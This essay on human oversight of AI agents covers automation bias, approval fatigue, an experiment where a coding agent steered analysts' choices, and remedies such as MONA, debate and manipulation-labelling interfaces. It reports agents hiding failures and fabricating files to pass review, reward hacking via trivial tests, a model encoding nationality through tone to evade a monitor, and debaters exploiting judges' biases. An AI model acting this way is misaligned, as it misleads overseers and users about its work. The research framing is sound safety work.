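An overseer who has time to read only the agent's summary can still refuse to approve the work. Companies and lawmakers rely heavily on that power. They regard an AI system as safer when it has a *human in the loop*, a person who reviews or approves the AI's actions before or while they take effect. For example, a radiologist confirms what software has flagged on a scan, or a coding agent asks for approval before it deletes a folder.

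There is a good case for keeping a human in the loop. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, criticise how companies arrange oversight but agree that somebody has to judge an agent's actions while it works. Developers build agents to choose their own steps, so nobody can list in advance everything an agent might do, and tests before release will miss some failures. Some damage is permanent, and an overseer can prevent it only by refusing the action beforehand. The overseer may also know things that the agent can't, for instance that a folder holds the only copy of a client's wedding photographs.

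### Noticing, judging and acting

An overseer's power to refuse protects people only if she uses it at the right moments. She has to notice that something is wrong, judge it for herself instead of relying on the system's account, and have the time and authority to stop it. Her success rates at these three steps multiply. If she notices 70% of harmful actions, judges 70% of those correctly and stops 70% of the ones she judged correctly, she stops only 34% of all harmful actions.

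Time is often the easiest of these to check. If an agent asks for approval 200 times a day, reviewing the requests takes more than three hours at a minute each, or about 17 minutes at five seconds each. A company that bought the agent to save time will probably plan for closer to 17 minutes.

An overseer's authority may exist only on paper. A bank clerk may be free to overrule the software that scores loan applications, but if she has to justify each override in writing and her manager counts them, she will soon stop. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework by researchers in psychology, computer science and law, requires an overseer to have both the understanding to see when action is needed and the control to take it. The researchers warn that badly designed oversight makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it.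 They judge oversight by whether harm becomes rarer or milder, which is a much harder test than whether somebody was present.

### Why attention and skill run down

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestion even when it is wrong. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic*, an Italian news report, describes a large test of a similar effect. Walter Quattrociocchi, Chiara Marcoccia and Valerio Capraro gave 3,132 people difficult questions across five experiments and always let them answer "I don't know". Participants who also saw an AI suggestion that the researchers had deliberately made wrong admitted ignorance far less often. Their accuracy fell to about a third of the level without AI, while their confidence nearly doubled. Paying people for right answers and penalising wrong ones weakened the effect only slightly.

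The suggestions in that study were always wrong, so it doesn't measure how often real systems mislead people. It also tested people on questions they found hard, and experts should do better on their own subjects. But overseers face many questions outside their expertise. Mitchell and colleagues mention experienced programmers who rely too much on an agent when it writes in a programming language they don't know well.

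Tiredness makes this worse. Coding agents often ask permission before they run a command or change a file, and users who have to approve one request after another stop paying close attention, which is called *approval fatigue*. Laziness isn't the only cause, because each request that turns out to be fine also gives users less reason to read the next one. Suppose one request in 500 is harmful and an overseer receives 100 a day. She will see a harmful request about once a working week, and if she approves everything unread she will be right 99.8% of the time.

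Overseers can also lose the skill they need to recognise a bad request. Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in industrial plants and aircraft in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Engineers automate a task because they think the human operator is unreliable, then depend on that operator to take over when the automation fails. He must handle the situations that the engineers found too hard to automate, using skills he no longer practises. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may require the most spending on operator training.

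A reviewer who catches fewer errors as a system improves can cancel out most of the improvement. Suppose a system errs 5% of the time and a reviewer catches 80% of the errors, so that uncaught errors make up 1% of its outputs. The developer then cuts the error rate to 1%, but the reviewer, who now hardly ever finds anything, starts catching only 20% of the errors. Uncaught errors still make up 0.8% of outputs. The system makes a fifth as many errors as before, but the people who depend on it are only slightly better off.

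Mitchell and colleagues think the same thing is happening with AI agents, which they sum up as "oversight degrades the overseer". The evidence is still thin. Much of it consists of programmers' own reports that they have become distant from the code they review, plus research on other kinds of automation. One study they cite found weaker connectivity between brain regions in people who wrote essays with a language model, but that doesn't show these people had become worse at judging essays.

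Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine gives the user a document to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while it works. That explains why overseeing an agent is harder, but it doesn't show that people can't learn to do it.

### Errors shaped to pass review

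In the calculation above, the reviewer catches a certain share of errors, regardless of where they come from, and a better reviewer catches more. This is reasonable if the system's mistakes don't depend on who checks them, but not once the developer uses the reviewer's verdicts to train the system.

Suppose an AI system writes 10,000 pieces of code that contain 500 errors. Of these, 400 make the program crash, and a human reviewer always notices them. The other 100 produce a wrong number in a tidy report, and the reviewer never notices those, so he catches 80% of the errors. The developer trains the system on the reviewer's verdicts, which discourages crashes. A program can stop crashing either by doing the job properly or by hiding the failure and carrying on. Suppose training produces each result in half of the 400 cases.

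| Per 10,000 pieces of code | Errors | Errors the reviewer catches | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 500 | 400 | 100 |
| After training | 300 | 0 | 300 |

Three times as many errors now reach the users, but the developer would see a great success, because the system makes fewer mistakes and the reviewer, who used to reject 4% of the code, now rejects none. In this example, the reviewer was already stopping all of the 400 errors, so training makes matters worse if it hides even one of them.

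Telling the reviewer to concentrate won't help, because he hasn't changed. Adding a colleague may not help either. If errors are random, a second reviewer who independently catches 80% of what the first one missed would cut the 100 remaining errors to 20. But after training, a second reviewer with the same habits as the first would miss all 300 remaining errors.

Real systems fall somewhere between these extremes. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, evaluators still caught about a third of the wrong answers after the model was trained. Agents also appear to hide failures even when they haven't been trained on one particular reviewer. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents that could not complete a task reported unsupported results, used a different source from the one requested or made up a file. An agent that can predict what its overseer won't open can easily get its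 work approved.

### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

Independent judgement is the hardest condition of good oversight to observe, because people who adopt someone else's opinion usually feel that it is their own. In October 2026 Anthropic published an experiment that avoided this problem by choosing the opinion at random. *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (Anthropic, 2026) presents the experiment as a test of the usual assumption that experts who hand work to an agent still make the important decisions themselves. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin) gives the full results.

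The study recruited 50 people who estimate causes and effects from data for a living. Each spent about an hour working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to find out whether an advice programme had helped the members of a fictional farming cooperative. The analysts then had to recommend extending or ending the programme. Their analysis involved four choices of method, each between two options that a competent analyst could defend.

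For each choice, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. Its instructions were to make an honest case for that option, never misrepresent the data, and switch if the data clearly supported the other option. The analysts knew nothing about this. Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*, a Ukrainian news report, gives the results for each choice.

| Choice | The two options | Analysts who chose the agent's side |
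|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Yield per hectare, or yield for the money spent | 92% |
| How to weight the farms | Equally, or by how much they produce | 90% |
| How to compare them | Adjusted yields, or changes in yield over time | 82% |
| Which farms to count | All members, or only those enrolled in the programme | 81% |

On average, analysts chose the option their agent favoured 86% of the time, compared with about 50% if the agent had had no influence. They were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when their agent favoured it than when it favoured the alternative. If no analyst went against the agent just to be contrary, the coin determined 72% of the choices and the analysts' own views determined the other 28%.

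When the agent disagreed with a position an analyst had already stated, the analyst switched in 60% of cases, compared with 6% when it agreed. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the paper, reports that in 77% of decisions the agent named its side before the analyst had taken one. In 39% of decisions, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

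Afterwards, Herdağdelen and colleagues asked the analysts to justify their choices. The analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately, but 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. None suspected that the agent had been assigned a side. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, concludes that asking people how much they relied on an AI doesn't reveal how much it influenced them.

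TecnoAndroid's report objects that accepting a convincing and sound argument does not mean giving up one's independence. That is true of any single decision. An analyst who agreed with a good case for measuring yield per hectare did nothing wrong. But the agents' arguments worked about as well whichever option the coin flip assigned them, so what the analysts found convincing usually depended on which case they happened to hear. The agent could influence them without deception by, in the researchers' words, "making the case for only one option".

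The analysts' final recommendation looked more independent of the agent. When the agent favoured extending the programme, 54% of analysts recommended extending it, compared with 36% when the agent favoured ending it. In the main analysis this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.069). By that stage the analysts had their own estimate of how much the programme had raised productivity, and the cooperative had given them a threshold of 3–4% to compare it with.

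However, their estimates depended on the four earlier choices. Herdağdelen and colleagues could predict 82% of the recommendations just from the sides the agent had drawn on those four, compared with 61% from always guessing the more common answer. They hadn't planned this analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the 86%. Still, it suggests that an overseer who saves her attention for the final approval may miss earlier choices that shape the recommendation.

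The experiment was limited to one task, made-up data and one model, Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers deliberately strengthened the agent's preferences to measure the effect, so it may be weaker in ordinary work. The analysts knew the statistical methods but not farming, and almost a third had two years' experience or less. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started. The most important limit is that both options were always reasonable, so the 86% measures how often people defer to an agent, not how often they accept its mistakes.

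The analysts with an agent made fewer mistakes. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, a Romanian report, describes a further 11 analysts who worked without one. Six of those 11 made serious errors of method, compared with three of the 50 who used the agent. The 11 also took longer, with a median of 90 minutes instead of 65. The groups weren't equivalent, since the 11 had chosen to work alone and had less experience on average. But if even part of the difference comes from the agent, it helped people avoid errors while making many of their choices for them.

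The experiment assigned the agent's side at random, which doesn't happen in ordinary use. When the researchers ran an agent without an assigned side, it picked the same five options in 91% of runs. An analyst choosing at random would match a given set of four choices one time in 16. If analysts follow the agent on each choice 86% of the time, independently of their other choices, more than half will match it on all four. Ten research teams could then reach the same conclusion and take their agreement as confirmation, when most of it came from one model.

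### What the law requires

The best-known legal requirement for a human in the loop is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act. Under it, developers must design "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or scores people for credit, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, spot anomalies, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

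These duties were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. An amendment the European Commission proposed in November 2025 postpones them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

On paper, Article 14 covers most of what an overseer needs, including the authority to act, which companies can easily overlook. Its weakness is that it treats awareness of automation bias as a defence. The analysts in Anthropic's experiment look for hidden influences in data for a living, and they didn't notice this one. The article also doesn't specify how many errors overseers must catch. Only systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features generally need two people to confirm a match, and this helps only to the extent that the two make different mistakes.

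Since February 2025, the Act has also banned some systems outright. The ban covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, where this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. It also covers systems that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or a difficult social or economic situation. A commercial therapy chatbot that encouraged its most suggestible users to take drugs, as the model trained by Williams and colleagues did with simulated users, might well fall under the ban. An agent that argues honestly for one of two statistical methods would not, so this ordinary kind of influence is left to the people who oversee the agent.

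In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and found two problems. People mostly can't do what the policies expect of them, so the policies don't provide the protection they promise. The policies also make it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial software, because having a person involved makes it look acceptable. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on the official who clicked "approve" instead of on the agency that bought the system or the firm that sold it. Critics in 2026 have called the reassurance that comes from having a person involved "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing.

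Green wants to shift the burden of proof to the agency, which would have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, before the public or its representatives approve the plan. He doesn't conclude that people should be removed from the loop. His proposal seems right and would apply equally well to companies, but it would be slow, and the system under review may be out of date within months.

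### Designing oversight that works

Oversight can work better than this. Mitchell and colleagues list many ways to improve it, several of which address weaknesses in the analysts' experiment. An overseer can write down her own view before she sees the agent's, so that she doesn't start from the agent's view. A system can show the best argument for each option instead of recommending one. Herdağdelen and colleagues propose similar changes. Turner suggests adding a standing instruction to the file that coding agents read before they start work, telling them to point out each judgement call and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently.

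Having overseers write down their view first would probably help less than it sounds. The analysts who had already stated a view still switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed. But a manager could use the notes to see how often an overseer abandons her first view after a disagreement, which neither the overseer nor the agent could have told her.

Other measures save the overseer's attention for the cases that need it. Developers can let an agent take harmless steps without asking, group related changes into a single review, and let software check whatever doesn't require judgement. If this cuts 200 daily requests to ten, an overseer who spent one minute on each request can spend 20 minutes on each without working longer. But somebody has to decide which steps are harmless, and a mistake in that decision will affect every later run.

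How the organisation sets up the overseer's job matters just as much. Mitchell and colleagues recommend breaks, rotation between tasks, regular practice without AI, and an end to productivity targets that penalise careful reading. They also recommend keeping the overseer separate from anyone who benefits from the approval. This is difficult with coding agents, because the programmer who wants the feature finished usually also approves the work.

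An employer can also measure whether oversight works by planting known errors in the agent's output and counting how many the overseer catches. With 50 planted errors, an overseer who catches 80% of errors in general will usually score between about 70% and 90%, which easily distinguishes her from someone who catches 20%. But the test includes only errors that the person planting them thought of, so an overseer could find them all and still miss the errors that training has shaped to get past her. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest recording how long reviews take, but they warn that this is workplace surveillance and open to Goodhart's law. For example, overseers who know they are being timed can wait a minute before they click.

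A single overseer cannot detect some kinds of influence, however alert she is. Each of the 50 analysts saw only her own agent, so none could have discovered that it was deciding for her. The pattern appeared when researchers compared all 50. Gaube and colleagues therefore describe layers of oversight. One person corrects individual outputs as they appear, others watch the system's behaviour across many cases and can have it retrained, and compliance officers enforce the rules on both. With these layers, a hospital might notice that its radiologists agree with the software more often every month, although each agreement looks sensible.

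Weak oversight is arguably still better than none. In the earlier example, a reviewer who catches only 20% of errors still reduces the error rate from 5% to 4%. He can also stop something blatant, which will occasionally matter more than all his other work. Users provided very weak oversight of the GPT-4o update, yet their reactions led OpenAI to withdraw it within days.

The argument holds if adding the reviewer changes nothing else. If the company feels reassured and releases a system that errs 7% of the time, a reviewer who catches 20% of the errors leaves 5.6% of outputs wrong, which is worse than the 5% system with no reviewer. Human oversight can also introduce errors and biases, as Gaube and colleagues point out. If the same reviewer wrongly overturns 2% of the 5% system's correct outputs, its total error rate rises to 5.9%. Such mistakes do little harm when a refusal only delays a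 harmless action, but when he replaces a correct diagnosis with a wrong one, they can do more harm than he prevents. Weak oversight is therefore most valuable for stopping actions that can't be undone, provided that nobody uses it as a reason to relax the other safeguards.

### When careless approvals become training data

Developers may also train on an overseer's approvals, as Cursor does with its users' reactions. Mitchell and colleagues describe what could happen if a tired overseer approves quickly and the developer treats her approval as evidence that the agent did well. Training would then make the agent more likely to produce whatever tired people approve, such as confident summaries and simple plans that are easy to skim. These would make it even easier for her to approve without thinking.

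Suppose an agent finishes a job in which one minor test failed, and it can either mention the failure in its summary or leave it out. A careful overseer usually accepts the honest summary because the failure is minor, and she often catches the omission because she runs the tests herself. A careless overseer approves nearly everything and hesitates only when she sees the word "failed". Their approval rates might look like these invented ones:

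| Summary | Careful overseer | Careless overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions the failed test | 90% | 80% |
| Leaves it out | 60% | 98% |

If half of the approvals come from careless reviews, the honest summary still wins, at 85% to 79%. If 70% do, the summary with the omission wins, at about 87% to 83%. The result changes when the share of careless reviews passes roughly 62%, so the same training method can improve or harm a system depending on how tired its users are. Below that share, training rewards candour and gives overseers a reason to keep reading, while above it, training rewards omission and more overseers stop reading because nothing alarming appears in the summaries any more.

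Mitchell and colleagues rightly call this a "potential" feedback loop, since nobody has yet shown the whole cycle in a working product, but researchers have observed parts of it. Users gave higher-than-average approval to conversations that had left them with false beliefs, and Cursor's model learned to avoid penalties by asking questions instead of attempting risky edits.

More feedback of the same kind wouldn't break the cycle, because users may not give low ratings to an agent that makes them careless. People tend to prefer fluent and agreeable answers, and early evidence suggests that they dislike designs that force them to think harder. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that developers should train on approvals only if they check them against an independent measure of how well people are overseeing the system. Developers could get such a measure by planting errors and counting how many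 people catch. If someone has just missed four out of five planted errors, their approval is weak evidence that the agent did its job.

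## Ways to protect the feedback from the system being judged

An employer can plant errors in an agent's output to measure how many an overseer misses, but this doesn't change the agent's incentives. Other remedies remove the agent's reward for misleading the overseer, give the overseer help, or have another AI do the overseer's job. We can judge each remedy by whether it reveals delayed or hidden harm, and whether it still works after the agent has influenced the person judging it.

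### Approving a step before its results are in

An agent that works in several steps can use an early step to make a later judgement easier to pass. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this in an experiment at Google DeepMind. A language model first wrote ten tests for a program, and another AI scored the tests for correctness. The model then wrote the program and earned points for the tests it passed. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same answer, and then a program that passed them without solving the problem.

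Developers usually deal with such tricks by noticing them and changing the reward, which doesn't help when nobody notices. *Myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval* (MONA) doesn't depend on anyone spotting the trick, because it changes which rewards the agent gets credit for. When ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts the agent's choice at step $i$, it counts the reward for that step and for every later step up to the last one, $T$. MONA counts only the reward for the step itself plus an approval score, $a_i$:

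$$\text{ordinary: } r_i + r_{i+1} + \dots + r_T \qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } r_i + a_i$$

The approval score is the overseer's estimate of how much the step will help with the rest of the task, made before anyone sees the results. This score is the agent's only reason to prepare for later steps, and it rewards the preparations that the overseer can see the point of.

Suppose that trivial tests earn 0.8 points in reward and approval together and lead to a program that earns 1 point, while thorough tests earn 0.9 and lead to a program that earns 0.5. Ordinary training adds the points from both steps, so it favours the trivial tests, by 1.8 to 1.4. MONA favours the thorough ones, by 0.9 to 0.8, because it leaves out the program's points when it scores the choice of tests. In the experiment, both methods used the same scores. The MONA model collected less reward but wrote better programs, as measured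 by separate, more demanding tests.

A second experiment shows how well an agent can hide what it is doing. The model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it based on the rewritten text alone. The researchers made up the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the "right" decision, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. Ordinary training taught the model to convey nationality through tone, and the monitor caught almost none of this. The model wrote approvingly of the low debt of a Welsh teacher whose income exceeded her expenses by $355 a year, but warned that an otherwise identical English teacher had very little money to spare. The model trained with MONA did about as well as possible without using nationality.

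MONA can prevent a harm that nobody has detected, which few remedies can do. But it doesn't reveal delayed harm. It relies on the overseer's forecast, so she will approve a harmful step if she wrongly expects it to turn out well.

Showing the overseer the outcome before she approves a step would undo MONA's protection. When Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen copy of the model finish the loan task and based approval on the result, the hidden code came back. Simulated hindsight improved the Princeton group's shopping assistants, but it addresses a different failure from MONA. The false claim about an 8K television is a single step that the customer misjudges, which hindsight corrects and MONA would not. Over a long task, though, hindsight also rewards any hidden strategy that makes the outcome look good. Even asking better forecasters carries some of this risk. In the loan task, traders in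 a prediction market might spot the code, expect the application to score well and bid accordingly, and the overseer would approve the step without learning why they favored it.

MONA also keeps an agent from learning good strategies that its overseer can't follow, such as the move in AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol that baffled expert players until it won the game. The researchers therefore advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025 and presented it as preparation for much more capable ones.

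An agent trained with MONA provably has an incentive to influence the approval it is about to receive, but none to influence later approvals. It could still win over the overseer with a persuasive case for its current step, but it would gain nothing by spending this week making her easier to please next week. The incentive to do that is what worried researchers about long-horizon training.

It is unclear how good the overseer's forecasts have to be. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) used the MONA paper's third test, a small grid world where an agent can block a camera and then score twice. In the original data, the agent cheated in 91.5% of runs with ordinary training. With MONA and perfect approval, it never cheated and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time. When Heath replaced the perfect approver with one that had learned from examples, the agent still never cheated,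 but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, so it may have needed more training.

### Excluding the reward that comes from changing the person

MONA ignores everything that happens after the current step. A more selective method keeps the future in view and ignores only one way of affecting it. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, start from a diagram of causes and effects. For the news app, it has two routes from the system's choice to its reward:

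- recommendation → what the user reads → clicks
- recommendation → the user's tastes → clicks

A *path-specific objective* rewards the system only for its direct effect on clicks, not for clicks it gains by changing the user's tastes. The developer scores each recommendation as if the user's tastes had developed as they would under some default, such as not changing at all. In the ten-day feed example, outrage beat balance only because it changed what the user liked, so the system chooses balance when her tastes are held at their starting point.

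The researchers illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in. An agent with a path-specific objective values the short path as if the person were still standing there, so pushing gains it nothing and it goes the long way. If the person happens to fall in, it takes the short path. (A decent agent would help the person out, but nothing in this reward covers that. The method removes a reason to do harm without adding a reason to care.)

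They then tested the method in the simulated news site that Krueger's group had built. It slowed the change in readers' preferences but did not stop it, with no meaningful loss of accuracy and less than 15% more training time. The simulated readers grew fonder of whatever they saw, so even random recommendations changed their preferences somewhat, and accurate ones changed them more by repeatedly showing the same topics. The method is safe only if the person's preferences are *stable*, meaning that a system that isn't trying to change them is unlikely to change them for the worse. The researchers think this may hold for political views, which already withstand influence from many directions, but they acknowledge that stability is hard to prove.

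There is also a practical obstacle, because nobody can observe how a reader with unchanged tastes would respond to a feed that would have changed them. Beyond a single step, the developer therefore has to estimate the excluded part in a simulation or make strong assumptions. Experiments on real readers can't replace the simulation or the assumptions.

A path-specific objective doesn't reveal harm, but it gives the system no extra reward for approval gained by changing the user. It suits a news feed better than a chatbot, because a chatbot that tutors students or gives honest financial advice does its job by changing what people believe. If a developer excluded all reward that passes through the user's beliefs, a tutor would get no credit for teaching. Excluding only the reward from manipulation would require a way to tell manipulation from teaching, which remains the hardest problem in this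 subject.

### Penalising changes in what people want

A developer can measure a system's effect on people and penalize the system for it. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) developed a way to do this in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They used records of what users had seen and chosen to train a model that predicts each user's next choice. The model first estimates the user's current preferences, using an assumption about how preferences lead to choices. The developer can then simulate how users' preferences would change under a new recommender before releasing it, and compare the result with a change that seems safe.

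The study used two comparisons, the user's initial preferences and their "natural" shift. The natural shift is how her preferences would change if she saw random recommendations. During training, the system earned points for how much users valued what they chose, judged by their preferences at that moment, their initial preferences and their natural ones.

| Recommender | Value by current preferences | Value by initial preferences | Value by natural preferences |
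|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Trained for long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with the penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender scores best on the measure that companies usually watch and worst on the other two. The penalty improved the other two, as it was bound to because training rewarded them directly. It also reduced current engagement by about 30%, and a company that accepts that loss has to compete with others that don't. Dung and Mai call such a loss a *safety tax* and list unwillingness to accept it among the ways a safety method can fail.

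The researchers simulated all the users and designed them so that a recommender would score higher by changing their preferences. With real users, a developer never sees the true preferences and has to rely on the learned model both to train the recommender and to check it. Carroll and colleagues also tried this. The learned model still ranked the recommenders correctly, but it estimated a total value of 7.17 across the three measures for one harmful, unpenalised recommender, about twice the true figure of 3.36.

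Choosing the baseline is harder than measuring the shift. A system penalized for every change from a user's initial preferences would have kept the person who came to love running from taking it up. In Tomašev and colleagues' model of changing values, people use an assistant for as long as its picture of them matches the values they hold. A user can therefore keep relying on an assistant when both have fallen behind a changing world, which the researchers call a trust trap. Penalizing changes from the user's initial preferences pushes towards this trap.

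Using natural preference shifts as a baseline allows for growth, but a random feed isn't the same as no feed. Carroll's group ideally wants to know how a person's preferences would develop if she had access to everything and could absorb it all. They use random recommendations instead because these at least aren't chosen to serve a goal. For a chatbot, the equivalent is unclear because random replies would be nonsense. A developer could compare users with people who don't use an assistant, but there are fewer such people each year, and many of them talk to people who do.

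Even so, this remedy can show a harmful influence before a system is released, and its result doesn't depend only on the person whom the system has changed. But somebody has to decide which changes are innocent. The researchers added two imperfect baselines, which spreads the risk of a wrong decision without removing it.

### Giving the judge a critic

The remedies so far change what the system is rewarded for. Another approach keeps the judge and gives her an AI that looks for faults. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to a reward model. Regularly during training, a language model read the system's output, looked for bad habits that the reward model seemed to encourage, and wrote penalties for them. In clinical counselling and creative writing, training on the reward model alone kept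 raising the score it gave, but results on outside tests eventually fell. With the penalties, training could run for longer and ended with better results. However, the language model can catch only habits that show in the text, so it would also miss advice that turns out badly a year later.

In *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AIs argue for different answers and a judge picks the winner. The judge may not know enough to find the flaw in an argument, but the opposing AI has a strong incentive to point it out. The method relies on the assumption that defending a lie is harder than refuting one.

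Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested a simple version of debate at Google DeepMind. A model solved mathematics problems, and a weaker model judged the solutions without seeing the right answers. The solver learned to exploit the judge, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. The researchers then also trained the solver as a critic, which argues that the solution is wrong and gains whatever reward the solver loses. With the critic, the judge's verdicts stayed about as reliable as at the start, and the solver's accuracy stayed close to its peak. That peak was only a little higher than without the critic, at 74.7% against 72.6%. Training with an automatic answer-checker reached 77.3%.

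The critic could also exploit the judge. In early runs without a word limit, its critiques kept getting longer, and it won almost every case because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words fixed this but left the critiques too short to make a subtle point. Kenton's group thinks debate training will probably teach the players to hack the judge unless developers restrict them.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) also compares debate with other ways of informing a weak judge and, like Kenton's group, uses tasks with checkable answers. Researchers need such tasks to tell whether the judge was right, but developers have the least need for debate on them because they can check the answers directly.

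### Why a debate can still sway the person who decides it

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on whether debate helps people judge little-known topics in science and technology, such as supersonic passenger aircraft. About half of the 507 participants started with a mistaken general belief about their topic. In the main experiment, each read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 that defended opposite statements, and the share who chose the correct statement rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI argued for one answer and participants could question it, which is closer to ordinary human feedback, the share went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that chance could explain.

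Debate therefore helped people who already held a mistaken belief, as a protection against influence should, but they were still wrong more than 40% of the time. Debate helped AI judges less. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though the fall may be due to chance.

A debater can also win by exploiting the judge's habits. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) wrote AI debates about detective stories in which one side accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most debates, one side used a rhetorical trick: planting an early impression, slipping in a logical fallacy, using professional-sounding jargon or writing at greater length. Each of the 369 participants judged one debate and earned a bonus for naming the culprit. The tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage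 points towards the side that used them, whether or not it was right. Length had the largest estimated effect, 11.1 points, but the study was too small to confirm the effect of any single trick.

The study may overstate how well tricks sway judges in some ways and understate it in others. The researchers kept only tricks that had swayed at least one of six AI judges. They also left the opponent's speeches unchanged when they added a trick to the other side, so nobody in the debate pointed out the fallacy, as a trained opponent might have done. On the other hand, the debaters weren't allowed to invent facts, and training could produce much better tricks than four from a textbook.

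The two experiments used different tasks, but combining their results gives a rough estimate of how much tricks could matter. If people pick the true side 57.6% of the time, and only the dishonest debater uses a trick worth 8.6 percentage points, that falls to 49%, and the benefit of debate is gone. If both debaters use tricks, the effects may cancel out, but training then rewards both for rhetoric.

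Debate does fairly well at revealing hidden facts, as long as the opponent knows them and the judge can follow the argument. If an assistant leaves out the year in which a fund lost 40%, an opponent can mention it. Debate works less well for delayed harm, because the opponent can only predict it. It also doesn't help when the judge's values have changed. An investor who has come to care more about quick gains will listen to both sides, understand the risk and still vote for the riskier fund.

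### Letting an AI judge by written principles

AI feedback replaces her vote with another model's comparison of the replies. The judging model doesn't depend on the assistant for company, has no stake in the outcome, and has no access to last month's conversations unless someone supplies them. The gratitude of the lonely man who joined a religious community wouldn't affect its judgment. A judge given a year of his conversations could detect that the assistant wrote warmly about that community and curtly about everything else, and rate it lower under a principle against exploiting loneliness.

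Principles could also directly target the AI's influence on users. Sharma and colleagues suggest that training a model on users' momentary satisfaction may not be enough to make it less disempowering, and that a reward model should explicitly score whether a reply leaves users more able to judge and act for themselves. Developers can apply such a rule before any user complains.

When an AI judges replies against written principles, people still choose the principles, but no person reads the individual replies and might sense that something is wrong. A judge working from a list is less likely to give the kind of vague warning that some testers gave before the GPT-4o release. A user's approval may result from manipulation, but it may also reflect something she knows about her own life that the judge doesn't. If the judge overrules her, the people who wrote the principles have more say over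 her assistant than she does.

An AI judge can also be influenced. The solver in Kenton's experiment learned to exploit one with no human involved, and it learned to exploit a weaker judge faster. Every trick in the detective debates had worked on at least one AI. According to Dung and Mai, AI feedback works even when the judging model and the model in training come from the same starting point, but two such models probably share many blind spots.

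AI feedback doesn't reveal delayed harm by itself either. Like a human evaluator, the AI judge sees only the reply and perhaps the conversation. But it can read far more conversations, so it can catch a harm that occurs in one in a thousand if one of its principles describes that harm.

### Warnings, limits and second opinions

The most direct way to protect the people who give feedback, or who simply use the system, is to tell them how the AI is manipulating them. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface that labels manipulative replies during a conversation. The user sees a warning after the chatbot's third reply. From then on, a tag beneath each manipulative reply shows the kind of pressure being used. Clicking the tag highlights the manipulative phrase, identifies the tactic and explains the hidden aim it may serve.

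In the experiment, 488 people asked for advice from a chatbot that was secretly steering them towards something harmful, such as risky investments. On a 100-point scale, their beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's aim without the interface and 3.3 points with it, a reduction of 78%. People with the interface also rated the chatbot's intentions lower, at 3.5 out of 7 compared with 5.0. Most didn't confront the chatbot. They offered no resistance in about 40% of their messages, and they disputed its claims about six times as often as they questioned its motives.

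This is a large effect, but it depends on having accurate labels of the chatbot's tactics. The labels came from the chatbot's own plan, because the researchers had instructed it to choose a tactic before writing each reply. When they tried to detect tactics from the text alone, a language model's labels agreed with those of two human readers barely better than chance, and the two readers agreed only moderately with each other. Labels taken from a deployed model's reasoning could also be misleading. The models that Williams and colleagues trained nearly always justified harmful replies in their reasoning as good for the user, so labels based on that reasoning would have made the replies look harmless.

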